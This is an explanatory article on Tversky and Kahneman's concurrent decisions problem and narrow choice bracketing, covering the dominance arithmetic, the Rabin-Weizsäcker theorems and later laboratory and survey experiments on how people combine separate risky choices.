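# Tversky and Kahneman's Concurrent Decisions Problem and the Cost of Narrow Framing

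## The two choices and the combination most people pick

In the concurrent decisions problem, a person makes two choices about money on one sheet of paper, the first between possible gains and the second between possible losses. Most people pick a pair of options that is worse, when combined, than another pair they could have picked. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (*Science*, 1981) as the third of ten short questions about how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. Economists have since used it as a standard example of the wider habit of making decisions one at a time when several of them affect the same total.

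Tversky taught at Stanford and Kahneman at the University of British Columbia, and their respondents were students at those universities who filled in brief questionnaires in a classroom. The students were instructed to imagine facing both decisions at once and to examine both before answering either.

The first decision offered two ways to gain:

- A: $240 for certain
- B: a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and otherwise nothing

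The second offered two ways to lose:

- C: $750 lost for certain
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise no loss

The 150 students who answered were choosing with imaginary money. Of these, 84% chose A over B and 87% chose D over C. Most (73%) chose A with D, and only 3% chose B with C. By subtraction, about 11% chose A with C and 14% chose B with D, though rounding brings the total to 101%.

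Neither majority answer looks strange by itself. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs weighted by their chances. It is $240 for A and $250 for B, so someone who takes A shows ordinary risk aversion, giving up $10 on average to avoid the risk. C and D both have an expected value of minus $750, so someone who takes D accepts a risk for no average benefit, in the hope of losing nothing. This behavior, called risk seeking, is common when people face a large and likely loss.

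### Adding the options up

Three of the four pairs are easy to add up because each includes a sure amount, which shifts every payoff of the other option. Adding A's $240 to D gives a gain of $240 or a loss of $760. Adding C's loss of $750 to B gives a gain of $250 or a loss of $750. A and C together give a certain loss of $510.

B with D is the only combination that involves two gambles, so the probabilities of its outcomes depend on how the gambles are related. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state that they assume the two are independent. If so, the chance that B wins and D costs nothing is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. The chance that B pays nothing and D costs $1,000 is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. In the remaining 37.5% of cases the total is zero, either because the win and the loss cancel or because neither occurs.

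| Pair | Possible totals | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A with D | 25%: gain $240; 75%: lose $760 | −$510 |
| B with C | 25%: gain $250; 75%: lose $750 | −$500 |
| B with D | 6.25%: gain $1,000; 37.5%: nothing; 56.25%: lose $1,000 | −$500 |

B with C offers the same chances of winning and losing as A with D, but each outcome is $10 better. The difference comes from the sure gain in option A. If Tversky and Kahneman had set it at $250 instead of $240, the two pairs would have had the same odds and payoffs, and nobody could have called either one a mistake.

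Neither A nor D is an error on its own. A very cautious person can choose A with C and accept a certain loss of $510. Someone who likes risk can choose B with D, the only pair that offers a chance of finishing $1,000 ahead. Of the four pairs, only A with D is worse than another available pair for everyone who prefers more money to less.

### Better odds, but not in every case

Decision theorists describe that last point as first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance. The chance of losing no more than $750 is 100% with B and C, and 25% with A and D. Both pairs give a 25% chance of gaining at least $240. The chance of gaining at least $250 is still 25% with B and C, but zero with A and D. A and D don't have the better chance at any amount, so B and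 C dominate.

The requirement to avoid dominated options is weak. The philosopher Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls it extremely modest, since it only requires preferring a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one, other things being equal. On its own, it lets people be as cautious or as reckless as they like. The result is therefore harder to excuse than ordinary risk aversion, which a critic can always attribute to taste.

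Dominance of this kind concerns odds, however, and a better set of odds can still turn out worse on the day. A more demanding relation holds when one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world, that is, however the draws fall, and better in at least one. Tversky and Kahneman kept the two relations apart in their 1986 article. With independent draws, B with C stands only in the first relation to A with D:

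| How the draws fall | Chance | A with D | B with C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B wins, D costs nothing | 6.25% | +$240 | +$250 | B with C ahead by $10 |
| B wins, D costs $1,000 | 18.75% | −$760 | +$250 | B with C ahead by $1,010 |
| B pays nothing, D costs nothing | 18.75% | +$240 | −$750 | A with D ahead by $990 |
| B pays nothing, D costs $1,000 | 56.25% | −$760 | −$750 | B with C ahead by $10 |

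So nearly one time in five, a person who picked the inferior pair, A with D, ends up $990 better off than someone who picked the superior pair, B with C. Someone who cares only about the final sum and its chances still has no reason to choose A with D, because it is equally likely to finish $1,010 behind, and it trails by $10 in the other two cases. If a single draw settled both gambles, so that B won exactly when D cost nothing, B with C would finish $10 ahead every time. The odds for each pair would stay the same, because each contains only one gamble. When the gambles are independent, people who choose A with D accept worse odds than they need to, but not an outcome that is certain to be worse.

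### The totals shown directly, and real money

Tversky and Kahneman tested which of the two totals people choose when both are already worked out for them. In Problem 4 of the 1981 article, 86 respondents chose between a 25% chance to win $240 with a 75% chance to lose $760, and a 25% chance to win $250 with a 75% chance to lose $750. All 86 took the second. Nobody seems to like A with D when it is shown as a total, so its popularity in the original problem must come from presenting the choice in two parts.

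This sets the problem apart from the most famous item in the same article, in which people choose differently between two programmes against a disease depending on whether the descriptions count lives saved or lives lost. In the disease problem, as Tversky and Kahneman remarked, it is not obvious which of the two conflicting preferences a person should give up, but in this one it is obvious once the two presentations are compared. They reported in 1986 that people are very surprised to learn that two preferences they thought quite reasonable have led them to a dominated option.

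Problem 4 is less informative about where the process goes wrong. Respondents saw only two of the four totals, already added up, so the result cannot distinguish people who never think of adding from people who think of it but find it too much trouble. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman leaned towards the first explanation. They called the adding relatively simple, noted that the instructions encouraged it, and concluded that respondents had apparently not considered that two sensible choices could combine into an untenable one. Three years later, *Choices, Values, and Frames* put more weight on difficulty, stating that compounding the outcomes of concurrent decisions exceeds the capabilities of intuitive computation even in simple problems. The two explanations are compatible, since hardly anyone may do a sum in their head even if it is easy on paper, but they suggest different remedies.

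In a note to the 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported a version with real payoffs, which addresses the worry that students answer carelessly when the money is imaginary. They divided every amount by 50, making A a sure gain of $4.80, B a chance to win $20, C a sure loss of $15 and D a chance of losing $20. They told a new group of 126 respondents that one in ten, drawn at random, would play the chosen gambles for money, with two fair coins deciding the outcomes. They also added a third decision with only positive payoffs so that no one could lose money overall. In this group, 67% chose A and 86% chose D; 60% chose A and D together, and 6% chose B and C together.

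The pattern therefore survives real payment, as the test was meant to establish, but the incentive was weak. After the division by 50, the two pairs differ by 20 cents, and with a one-in-ten chance of playing, a respondent who chose the wrong pair gave up two cents on average. Incentives that small can show that the answers don't depend on the money being hypothetical, but they give respondents little reason to do the arithmetic.

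### Risk attitudes and the minimal account

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation has two parts. The first draws on prospect theory, their account of choice under risk, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weight the probabilities instead of taking them at face value. People are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. The step from a gain of $10 to a gain of $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. A gain of $240 therefore feels more than 24% as good as a gain of $1,000, and a loss of $750 feels more than 75% as bad as a loss of $1,000. This favours the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second.

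Diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts doesn't quite explain the preference for A on its own. B's 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, $10 more than A, so B would still be ahead if sensitivity diminished only very slightly. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities but give certain outcomes their full weight. This makes B's chance of winning look worse beside the certain $240, and D's 75% chance of losing look less bad beside the certain loss of $750.

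These attitudes explain why people like A and why they like D, but not why they end up with both. Someone with the same attitudes who applied them to the totals would choose B and C, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, over A and D, which give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The explanation must therefore also include that respondents treat the problem as two separate choices and value each from its own zero point.

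Tversky and Kahneman saw this as an instance of a general tendency. They proposed that people usually evaluate an act in a "minimal account", which includes only the act's direct consequences. For a gamble, the minimal account includes the money won or lost in that gamble, but not the person's other assets or the results of earlier gambles. They thought people evaluate acts this way because it is simpler and takes less mental effort, because it fits the intuition that consequences should be causally linked to acts, and because people notice changes in their fortunes more than steady states.

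People tend to use a minimal account, but they do depart from it, as Tversky and Kahneman's own examples illustrate. A bettor who is $140 down after an afternoon at the races may see a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot as a chance to break even, which brings the earlier losses into the account. In another of the ten problems, 68% of respondents would make a 20-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so if the calculator cost $125. A strictly minimal account would contain the same $5 and the same drive in both versions. The respondents evidently also considered the price of the calculator, though not the price of the jacket they were buying on the same trip. In their 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky called this middle case a "topical" account, whose limits follow the subject of the decision. On that view, the two-part layout of the concurrent decisions problem would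 matter a good deal, since it presents the gain and the loss as separate topics.

### Narrow and broad bracketing

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) use more general terms for this distinction. People bracket broadly when they assess the consequences of many choices together, and narrowly when they make each choice in isolation. Some authors call narrow bracketing "narrow framing"; the two terms mean the same here. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), the economists Rabin and Weizsäcker defined the idea precisely enough to prove results about it. A narrow bracketer applies their preferences over lotteries separately to each set of options, here once to A and B and once to C and D. A broad bracketer applies the same preferences once, to the set of all available combinations, here the four pairs in the first table.

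Under this definition, both narrow and broad bracketers can be cautious or bold, which limits what we can infer from one person's answers. Someone who chooses A with D is not bracketing broadly, provided they want more money and can do the sum, because they would see that B with C gives a better total. They may still have considered the other decision, since someone who gave the total a little weight might choose the same way. People who avoid A with D may also be bracketing narrowly. A student who dislikes risk in both gains and losses will pick A with C without adding anything up, and a student who enjoys risk in both will pick B with D.

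If students' answers to the two decisions were unrelated, the share choosing both A and D would be 84% of 87%, or 73%, which is what Tversky and Kahneman observed. In the paid version, the same calculation gives 58%, against an observed 60%. This is what one would expect if respondents treated the decisions as two unrelated questions, although a group-level match could also arise if individuals combined the decisions in different ways that happened to offset one another.

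## What theory proves about deciding one choice at a time

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that nearly every stable attitude to risk leads to a dominated combination in some pair of choices, if the person applies it to one choice at a time. Most of the students who chose A with D were cautious about a gain and bold about a loss, but people can make this kind of mistake without that mix of attitudes.

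Their argument uses a lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery, and its risk premium, which is its expected value minus its certainty equivalent. The risk premium is positive for someone who dislikes the risk and negative for someone who seeks it.

### The original problem in certainty equivalents

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value function of prospect theory. A gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. If probabilities are left unweighted for simplicity, B has a value of 0.25 × 1,000^0.88, and the sure gain with the same value is $1,000 × 0.25^(1/0.88), or $206.94. For D, the equivalent sure loss is $1,000 × 0.75^(1/0.88), or $721.15. The factor of 2.25 cancels because it multiplies the values of both the gamble and the sure loss.

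| Lottery | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $250 | $206.94 | $43.06 |
| D | −$750 | −$721.15 | −$28.85 |

B is D with $1,000 added to every outcome, but the extra $1,000 raises the certainty equivalent by only $928.09. The $71.91 shortfall is the difference between the two risk premiums, and a well-chosen pair of offers can cost this person that amount.

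Suppose the first decision is between B and a sure $207, and the second is between D and a sure loss of $722. A narrow bracketer with this value function takes the $207, which is slightly more than B is worth to them, and takes D, which they find slightly better than losing $722. Together these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $207 and a 75% chance of losing $793. The opposite choices would have given a 25% chance of gaining $278 and a 75% chance of losing $722, which is $71 better in both cases. If the sure amounts were a few cents closer to the certainty equivalents, the cost would be almost $72.

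With Tversky and Kahneman's own amounts, $240 and −$750, choosing A and D costs the chooser only $10, but the prediction is robust. The chooser prefers A to B by about $33 and D to C by about $29, and would make the same two choices with any exponent below about 0.97.

### Any change in the risk premium is enough

Rabin and Weizsäcker's first proposition generalises this construction. Take any lottery and a shifted version of it, with the same sum added to every outcome. If a narrow bracketer's risk premiums for the two versions differ by more than some amount, there is a pair of independent decisions, with two options each, in which that person gives up at least that amount for nothing. The proof takes five steps:

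1. Call the version with the larger risk premium H and the other one L. H is L with a sum s added to every outcome (s may be negative).
2. Offer H against a sure payment slightly above H's certainty equivalent. The person takes the payment.
3. Offer L against a sure payment slightly below L's certainty equivalent. The person takes the lottery.
4. The person now holds L plus the certainty equivalent of H. The opposite answers would have given H plus the certainty equivalent of L, which is the same as L plus s plus the certainty equivalent of L.
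5. Both totals contain the same gamble, so they differ only by a fixed sum. Apart from the small margins in steps 2 and 3, that sum is H's risk premium minus L's.

The proof makes few assumptions about the person. They must be able to compare any two lotteries, prefer more money to less, and have a certainty equivalent for every lottery, meaning a sure amount they value as much as the lottery. The proof doesn't assume expected utility, the standard theory in which people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities, so it applies equally to people who distort probabilities, as in prospect theory.

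The proof also doesn't require losses or a switch from caution to boldness. Suppose someone is risk averse throughout and values every gain at its square root. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to this person, so they prefer a sure $26. An even chance of $100 or $200 is worth $145.71, so they prefer it to a sure $145. Together, their two choices give an even chance of $126 or $226, whereas the opposite choices would have given an even chance of $145 or $245. They end up $19 worse off merely because they become less cautious as the amounts rise, a pattern most economists regard as normal and even sensible.

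### Who is safe when the lotteries are independent

The construction fails only if the risk premium stays the same when any fixed sum is added to or subtracted from every outcome of the lottery. Within expected utility theory, this describes people with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose utility for x dollars has the form a − b × e^(−rx). The number r measures caution and is positive for risk-averse people and negative for risk-seeking people. As r approaches zero, the person becomes risk neutral, caring only about expected value. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies every e^(−rx) by the same factor, so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly that sum.

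With r at 0.001 per dollar, for example, B is worth $172 and D is worth −$828, and both risk premiums are $78. Someone with this r chooses A and C, and accepts a certain loss of $510. No CARA chooser could pick A with D, whatever the value of r. Preferring D means that D is worth at least −$750. B must be worth exactly $1,000 more than D, so it would be worth at least $250, but preferring A means that B is worth no more than $240.

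Rabin and Weizsäcker note that CARA choosers never end up with a dominated combination of independent lotteries. For these choosers, the certainty equivalent of two independent lotteries together is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents. Picking the best option in each decision therefore gives the best combination, so narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices.

Outside expected utility theory, a constant risk premium isn't enough. The median, the middle outcome of a lottery, illustrates the gap. Someone who values lotteries by their median has a constant risk premium, because adding $10 to every outcome adds $10 to the median. But adding an independent gamble can change which of two lotteries has the higher median, and a variant of the same trick exploits this:

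- The person first chooses between a sure $9 and a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has a median of $10, so they take it.
- They also choose between two lotteries. One pays $11 with a 60% chance and otherwise $1. The other pays $20 with a 36% chance, $10 with a 48% chance, and otherwise nothing. The medians are $11 and $10, so they take the lottery that pays $11 or $1.

If the draws are independent, the two choices together pay $21, $11 or $1, with chances of 36%, 48% and 16%. The opposite choices would have paid $29, $19 or $9 with the same chances.

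In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) identified exactly which preferences let someone make each decision in isolation and never end up with a dominated combination of independent lotteries. Under mild continuity assumptions, the certainty equivalent must be a weighted average of the certainty equivalents of CARA choosers with different attitudes to risk. This allows more than CARA preferences alone. For example, it includes someone who averages a cautious CARA valuation with an equally bold one, and who might pay $1 to insure against a 1% risk of losing $100 and also pay $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100.

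The exceptions remain limited, though. Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that CARA is not the family that best fits people's choices, because laboratory subjects tend to become less risk averse as the amounts rise. They caution that most such estimates ignore income from outside the experiment, and so already assume that subjects bracket narrowly.

### How much a single pair can cost

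A departure from CARA could be real but too small to matter. Rabin and Weizsäcker's second proposition puts an amount of money on it, for people who maximise expected utility with a smooth, increasing utility function. They define K as the distance between the person's utility curve v and the nearest CARA curve c, over a given range of payoffs:

K = the minimum over all CARA curves c of the maximum over all utility levels y of |v⁻¹(y) − c⁻¹(y)|

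Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the best fit may be a limit that no single CARA curve attains. The distance is measured along the horizontal money axis, so K is in dollars. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that, for any amount below K, some pair of independent choices within the range costs a narrow bracketer more than that amount.

A CARA curve has three adjustable numbers. The CARA curve closest to the person's curve must lie at the full distance K from it in at least four places, on alternating sides, because otherwise a small adjustment would bring it closer. Rabin and Weizsäcker use these four points to construct two lotteries. They show that at least one of the lotteries can be shifted up or down within the range until its risk premium has changed by K. The five steps above then give the pair of choices.

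K is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so some pairs of choices may cost more. K also depends heavily on the range of payoffs. Take someone who weighs each dollar of loss 2.25 times as heavily as a dollar of gain. For this person, the risk premium is $27.78 for an even chance of winning or losing $100 and zero for an even chance of winning $200 or nothing, so a suitable pair of choices costs almost $28. If every amount is 100 times larger, so is the cost. For this and most other utility functions in common use, K grows without limit as the range widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker call this a strong result but hesitate to rely on it, since people are less likely to consider a decision in isolation when a large amount of money is at stake.

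### Partial narrow bracketing

Full narrow bracketing is an extreme assumption, because most people presumably give the total some thought. For their third proposition, Rabin and Weizsäcker borrow a formula from the economists Barberis and Huang that mixes both ways of deciding. For two decisions with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the person maximises

U = w × E[u(x₁ + x₂)] + (1 − w) × (E[u(x₁)] + E[u(x₂)])

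where E stands for the expected value and w is the weight on the combined outcome. Full narrow bracketing corresponds to w = 0 and full broad bracketing to w = 1. The proposition is that if u is smooth and not CARA, a pair of decisions that produces a dominated choice exists for every w below 1, however close. Each decision is between a sure payment and a 50/50 gamble.

The proof uses small gambles around two different sure amounts at which the person's local risk aversion differs. The part of the formula that concerns the total is the same for both gambles, because the total is the same. The part that concerns each decision alone differs, so the person demands more compensation for one gamble than for the other. A sure payment between those two amounts makes them refuse the cheaper risk and accept the more expensive one.

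This result proves that a loss exists but sets no minimum size for it. When w is close to 1, the gap between the two levels of compensation may be tiny. In the original problem, with the 1992 value function in place of u, a fully broad bracketer chooses B with D, and A with D becomes the best pair only once the separate evaluations carry about 60% of the weight. To exploit someone who brackets only slightly narrowly, one would have to design the choices around that person's preferences.

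### Correlated lotteries

Even a CARA chooser can lose money by deciding separately when the lotteries depend on each other. Suppose one ticket pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $1,000 if the same coin lands tails. A CARA chooser with r at 0.001 values each ticket at just under $380 and would exchange either for a sure $380. Someone who makes both exchanges separately receives $760 for two tickets that together are certain to pay $1,000. This person loses $240 however the coin lands, which is worse than the loss in the original problem, where A with D sometimes finishes ahead. If each ticket depended on a different coin, the same two exchanges would be correct by this person's own standards.

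Risk seekers have the opposite problem. With r at −0.001, they would pay $620 for each ticket, or $1,240 for two tickets that together guarantee $1,000. Only someone who values each ticket at exactly $500 is safe from both kinds of offer. Rabin and Weizsäcker state the general result as a version of Bruno de Finetti's theorem about sets of bets that are certain to lose money. For any narrow bracketer who isn't risk neutral, there is a series of choices between correlated gambles that leads to a dominated combination. They build on *Dutch Books*, in which Diecidue and Wakker (2002) recast de Finetti's principle as a condition on one person's preferences at a single moment, so it no longer involves a contest with a bookmaker.

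The reason is that expected values add up whether or not the lotteries are related, while a CARA chooser's certainty equivalents are sure to add up only when the lotteries are independent. Risk neutrality is a much stricter requirement than CARA, since it rules out any dislike of risk at any scale. The original problem is striking because its gambles are independent, so the students could go wrong without overlooking any connection between the draws.

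### Grouping several sources of income

People rarely consider all their money together or every dollar separately. They might put their salary and rent in one budget and their investments in another. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, extended the theorems to such cases. In their model, a person groups sources of income and adds up the income within each group. The person then finds the certainty equivalent of each total, using that group's own utility function, and adds up the certainty equivalents.

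Their first proposition covers income from sources that may be correlated. A person's preferences respect dominance in every case only if they are equivalent to expected utility over total income, with all the sources in one group. Only a risk-neutral person can split the sources into several groups without ever violating dominance, because grouping makes no difference to their choices.

If the sources are independent, Ke and Zhang's second proposition allows more than one group, but every group must use the same CARA utility function. Someone who is steadily cautious with savings and steadily bold with gambling money has a constant risk premium within each group, but the two premiums differ. They would exchange a lottery for a small sure sum when dealing with savings, but refuse a larger sum for an identical lottery when dealing with gambling money. Mu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion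 about organisations. If a bank's trader picks futures contracts and its administrator picks insurance policies without consulting each other, their choices are guaranteed to avoid dominated combinations only if both have the same averaged-CARA preferences.

The third proposition compares ways of grouping income sources. A person who groups salary with rent will never violate dominance in choices that affect only those two, but this guarantee doesn't cover choices that affect both salary and investments if investments are in a separate group. Merging groups extends the guarantee to more combinations of income sources, and in this sense Ke and Zhang show that coarser grouping makes dominance easier to satisfy. The comparison doesn't rank every pair of people, because moving rent from the salary group to the investment group removes the guarantee for one combination and adds it for another.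 It also doesn't measure how often someone violates dominance or how much they lose.

Zhang's earlier paper, *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (2021), models decisions with two sources of risk. A narrow bracketer in this model replaces each source with its certainty equivalent and then evaluates the two sure amounts together. The model distinguishes this from correlation neglect, in which a person combines the sources but wrongly treats them as independent. Either habit would lead someone to give up the two coin tickets for $760, but correlation neglect can't explain choosing A with D, because the draws in that problem are independent. Zhang leaves out partial narrow bracketing, partly on the ground that averaging a broad and a narrow evaluation takes more effort than doing either, which makes it an odd way to simplify a decision.

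In *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, Vorjohann (2023) instead links the two habits and treats correlation neglect as the central flaw in narrow decisions. In that model, the person evaluates each group as if everything outside it stayed at a familiar reference point, then adds up the expected utilities. Ke and Zhang add certainty equivalents because adding utilities can distort choices even without risk. For example, someone with diminishing sensitivity would rank $1 from each of two sources above $2 from one. Both methods predict the same choices in the original problem. The options in one decision don't depend on the answer to the other, so either sum is largest when the person picks the preferred option in each.

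### Frequency and welfare

All these results concern what can happen to a narrow bracketer when the choices involve the right amounts of money. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they haven't explored how often such choices arise naturally, or whether anyone trying to make money would want to create them and be able to. They point out that one bad pair is enough to make a person's whole set of decisions dominated, so the risk grows with the number and variety of decisions. That argument makes some violation likely over a lifetime of choices, but it could cost as little as a few cents.

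The theorems also provide little information about welfare, because narrow bracketing can make people worse off without leading them to a dominated choice. Suppose the person who counts losses at 2.25 times their size is now offered two independent bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Each bet alone has a value of 100 − 112.50, or −12.50, so a narrow bracketer refuses both. Together, the bets give a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200, which to the same person is as good as a sure $37.50. Refusing both bets is not a dominated choice, since it avoids any chance of a loss, and someone more cautious would be right to refuse. Measuring the full harm from narrow bracketing would require knowing people's actual preferences as well as the choices they face.

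## What experiments show about how people combine choices

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested their theory with two experiments, a laboratory study in London and a survey in the United States. The London study had 190 participants, mostly students. It kept the layout of the original problem but changed the amounts, so that A was a sure gain of £2.40, B a 25% chance of £10, C a sure loss of £7.50 and D a 75% chance of losing £10. The day before, the researchers emailed participants that each would receive £22 for coming and might gain or lose from there. They gave this early notice partly to let participants start thinking of the £22 as their own, so that losing some of it would feel like a loss.

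Each participant saw one of four versions:

| Version | Participants | A with C | A with D | B with C | B with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small amounts, paid | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Small amounts, imaginary | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Amounts 100 times larger, imaginary | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Small amounts, paid, four totals displayed | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

Paying people made little difference, since a gap between 28% and 34% could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Larger amounts raised the share choosing A with D from 34% to 54% (p = 0.04), so higher stakes did not lead these participants to consider the two choices together, at least with imaginary money.

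The last version offered a single choice among the four pairs, with the payoffs already added up. This display kept everyone from picking A with D, the pair that was worse for everyone, but it did not make people cautious, since about half picked B with D, the riskiest pair.

### Why 28% and not 60%

In the paid version of 1981, 60% chose A with D, compared with 28% in London. Most of this difference seems to come from different tastes for risk, rather than from Londoners being better at combining their choices. Only 49% of Londoners took A, against 67% in 1981, and 68% took D, against 86%. If their two answers had been unrelated, 33% would have chosen both, which is close to the actual share.

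It is unclear why the tastes differed. Few of the 1981 respondents got to play, and none could lose money overall. The Londoners all played, had £22 to draw on, and knew from the email that gains and losses were about equally likely. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not vary these features separately.

Stronger incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing*, a 2016 working paper published in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* in 2019, Koch and Nafziger gave the problem to 643 first-year students at Aarhus University in Denmark. They paid just one student for it, a much weaker incentive than in 1981, yet only 32% chose A with D.

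### The American survey

In the survey, 1,130 members of a panel recruited to represent American households answered questions about imaginary lotteries. Rabin and Weizsäcker added three new problems to the original one, using only 50/50 gambles. In the new problems, as in the original, A and D together are worse than B and C.

| Problem | A or B | C or D | A with D | B with C | Chose A with D | Same, totals displayed |
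|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +$240, or 25% chance of +$1,000 | −$750, or 75% chance of −$1,000 | +$240 or −$760 | +$250 or −$750 | 66% | 6% |
| Example 2 | $0, or −$500/+$600 | −$500, or −$1,000/$0 | −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or +$100 | 50% | 29% |
| Example 3 | +$1,500, or +$1,000/+$2,100 | −$500, or −$1,000/$0 | +$500 or +$1,500 | +$500 or +$1,600 | 50% | not tested |
| Example 4 | +$850, or +$100/+$1,600 | −$650, or −$1,550/+$100 | −$700 or +$950 | −$550 or +$950 | 40% | 3% |

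In Example 3, no pair of choices can produce an overall loss, so people who add up their choices have no reason to gamble to avoid one. They would take gamble D only if they enjoyed risk when every outcome was a gain, yet 67% of participants took it. In Example 4, choosing A and C gives a sure $200, and no other pair has a higher average, so any cautious person who adds up their choices should take that pair. When the problem was presented as two decisions, 35% did, compared with 72% when the totals were displayed.

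In Example 2, even with the totals in front of them, 29% chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing over an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation, but offer two that they call bad. People may have liked the option with fewer numbers, or the $1,000 loss may have looked bigger beside a small gain. Narrow bracketing cannot be the cause, because there was only one decision to make. Some of the dominated choices in the two-part version, which 50% of people made, may have had the same cause, so probably fewer than 50% went wrong by deciding separately.

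Rabin and Weizsäcker compared two groups that faced the same 16 combinations of choices, divided into decisions differently. Broad bracketers, who consider their decisions together, should have chosen alike in both groups. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculated from the overlap between the groups that broad bracketers who prefer more money to less could account for at most 33% of the choices, however varied their tastes.

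They also fitted a statistical model with two types of people, fully narrow and fully broad bracketers, who share one utility function and sometimes make random errors. In the best fit, 89% of people bracketed narrowly and 11% broadly. A model with only broad bracketers did hardly better than random guessing. The broad share stayed at 11% when the two types had different utility functions, but the model still assumed that everyone within a type had the same tastes and that nobody fell between the two types.

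The estimated utility function also gives a value for K, the lower bound on the worst-case cost of a single pair of choices. For payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500, K is about $183. This is a prediction about choices designed to exploit the average respondent. In the problems people actually answered, choosing A and D cost at most $75 on average.

### A test that narrow bracketing could fail

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, object that experiments like these can refute broad bracketing but cannot test narrow bracketing, because a narrow bracketer with the right attitude to risk could choose any of the four pairs. The 89% estimate avoids this problem only by assuming that people share the same tastes.

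Their own design replaces pairs of options with budgets. Participants completed five rounds on paper, dividing tokens between two uses in each. Some rounds had one budget and others had two, whose proceeds were added together. A quiz beforehand checked that participants could calculate their pay from two budgets. One randomly chosen round counted for payment.

In one round of the risk experiment, the first budget held 10 tokens. Each token placed on "low" paid $1 if a die landed on 1 to 3, and each token placed on "high" paid $1.20 if it landed on 4 to 6. The second budget held 16 tokens, each of which paid $1 for a winning bet on either side. High bets are better value in the first budget, so a broad bracketer should buy them there before buying any in the second. Placing all 10 tokens from the first budget on high, and 14 from the second on low and 2 on high, pays $14 for any roll.

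People most often split the first budget into 4 on low and 6 on high, and split the second evenly. That pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. Putting the whole first budget on high and splitting the second into 12 on low and 4 on high would have paid the same $12 on a low roll but $16 on a high one.

Ellis and Freeman tested for narrow bracketing by repeating some budgets while changing what was presented with them. The 10-token budget appeared twice beside another budget and once alone. A narrow bracketer must divide it the same way each time, whatever their taste for risk. Of the 99 participants, 54 divided it identically when it appeared alone and in one of the two rounds that paired it with another budget.

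The second experiment, with 102 participants, replaced the two halves of the die with two anonymous people who would receive the money. Someone who wants both people to end up with the same total can give the first person $14 and the second $2 from one budget, then give the first $0 and the second $12 from the other budget. Most participants instead split each budget roughly equally.

In the third experiment, 101 participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a formula turned the final basket into cash:

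pay = $0.40 × (√apples + √oranges)²

The formula paid more for variety, and a printed table showed the pay for every basket. Personal taste should not affect the choice, because anyone who wants more money should want the same basket. In one round, the first budget bought 10 pieces of fruit in any mix, and the second bought 8 apples, 12 oranges or a mixture. The best plan was to buy only apples with the first and only oranges with the second, which paid $17.56. Choosing the best basket for each budget separately gave a total of 9 apples and 11 oranges, worth $15.96.

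Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found 40–43% of participants consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, allowing for a couple of small slips, such as a token or two out of place. Even with that allowance, random choices in the risk and social experiments would pass the full test of narrow bracketing only about once in 100,000 tries. Ellis and Freeman then matched each person to the model that best described their choices, penalizing models flexible enough to fit almost anyone. By this measure, 74% were narrow bracketers, 13% were broad bracketers and 6% were in between.

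Ellis and Freeman also used the shopping experiment to test whether people fail to bracket broadly because they dislike the lopsided choices that broad bracketing requires, such as spending a whole budget on apples. One round required two lopsided choices and another only one, and about as many people passed the test of broad bracketing in each. Few participants settled one budget in isolation and then adjusted the other to suit it. In the round described above, at most 7 of the 101 did so.

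### Trying to profit from narrow bracketers

If narrow bracketers value the same thing differently in two simultaneous choices, someone should be able to sell it to them where they value it more and buy it back where they value it less. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* that an observer can tell narrow from broad bracketers from their choices if and only if this price difference exists.

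Fallucchi and Kaufmann's first experiment used work to distinguish broad from narrow bracketing. Extra tasks usually feel more burdensome on top of a long stint than a short one, so the pay people demand for them depends on whether they count the work they already have. Fallucchi and Kaufmann varied the amount of work between groups and could reject broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing.

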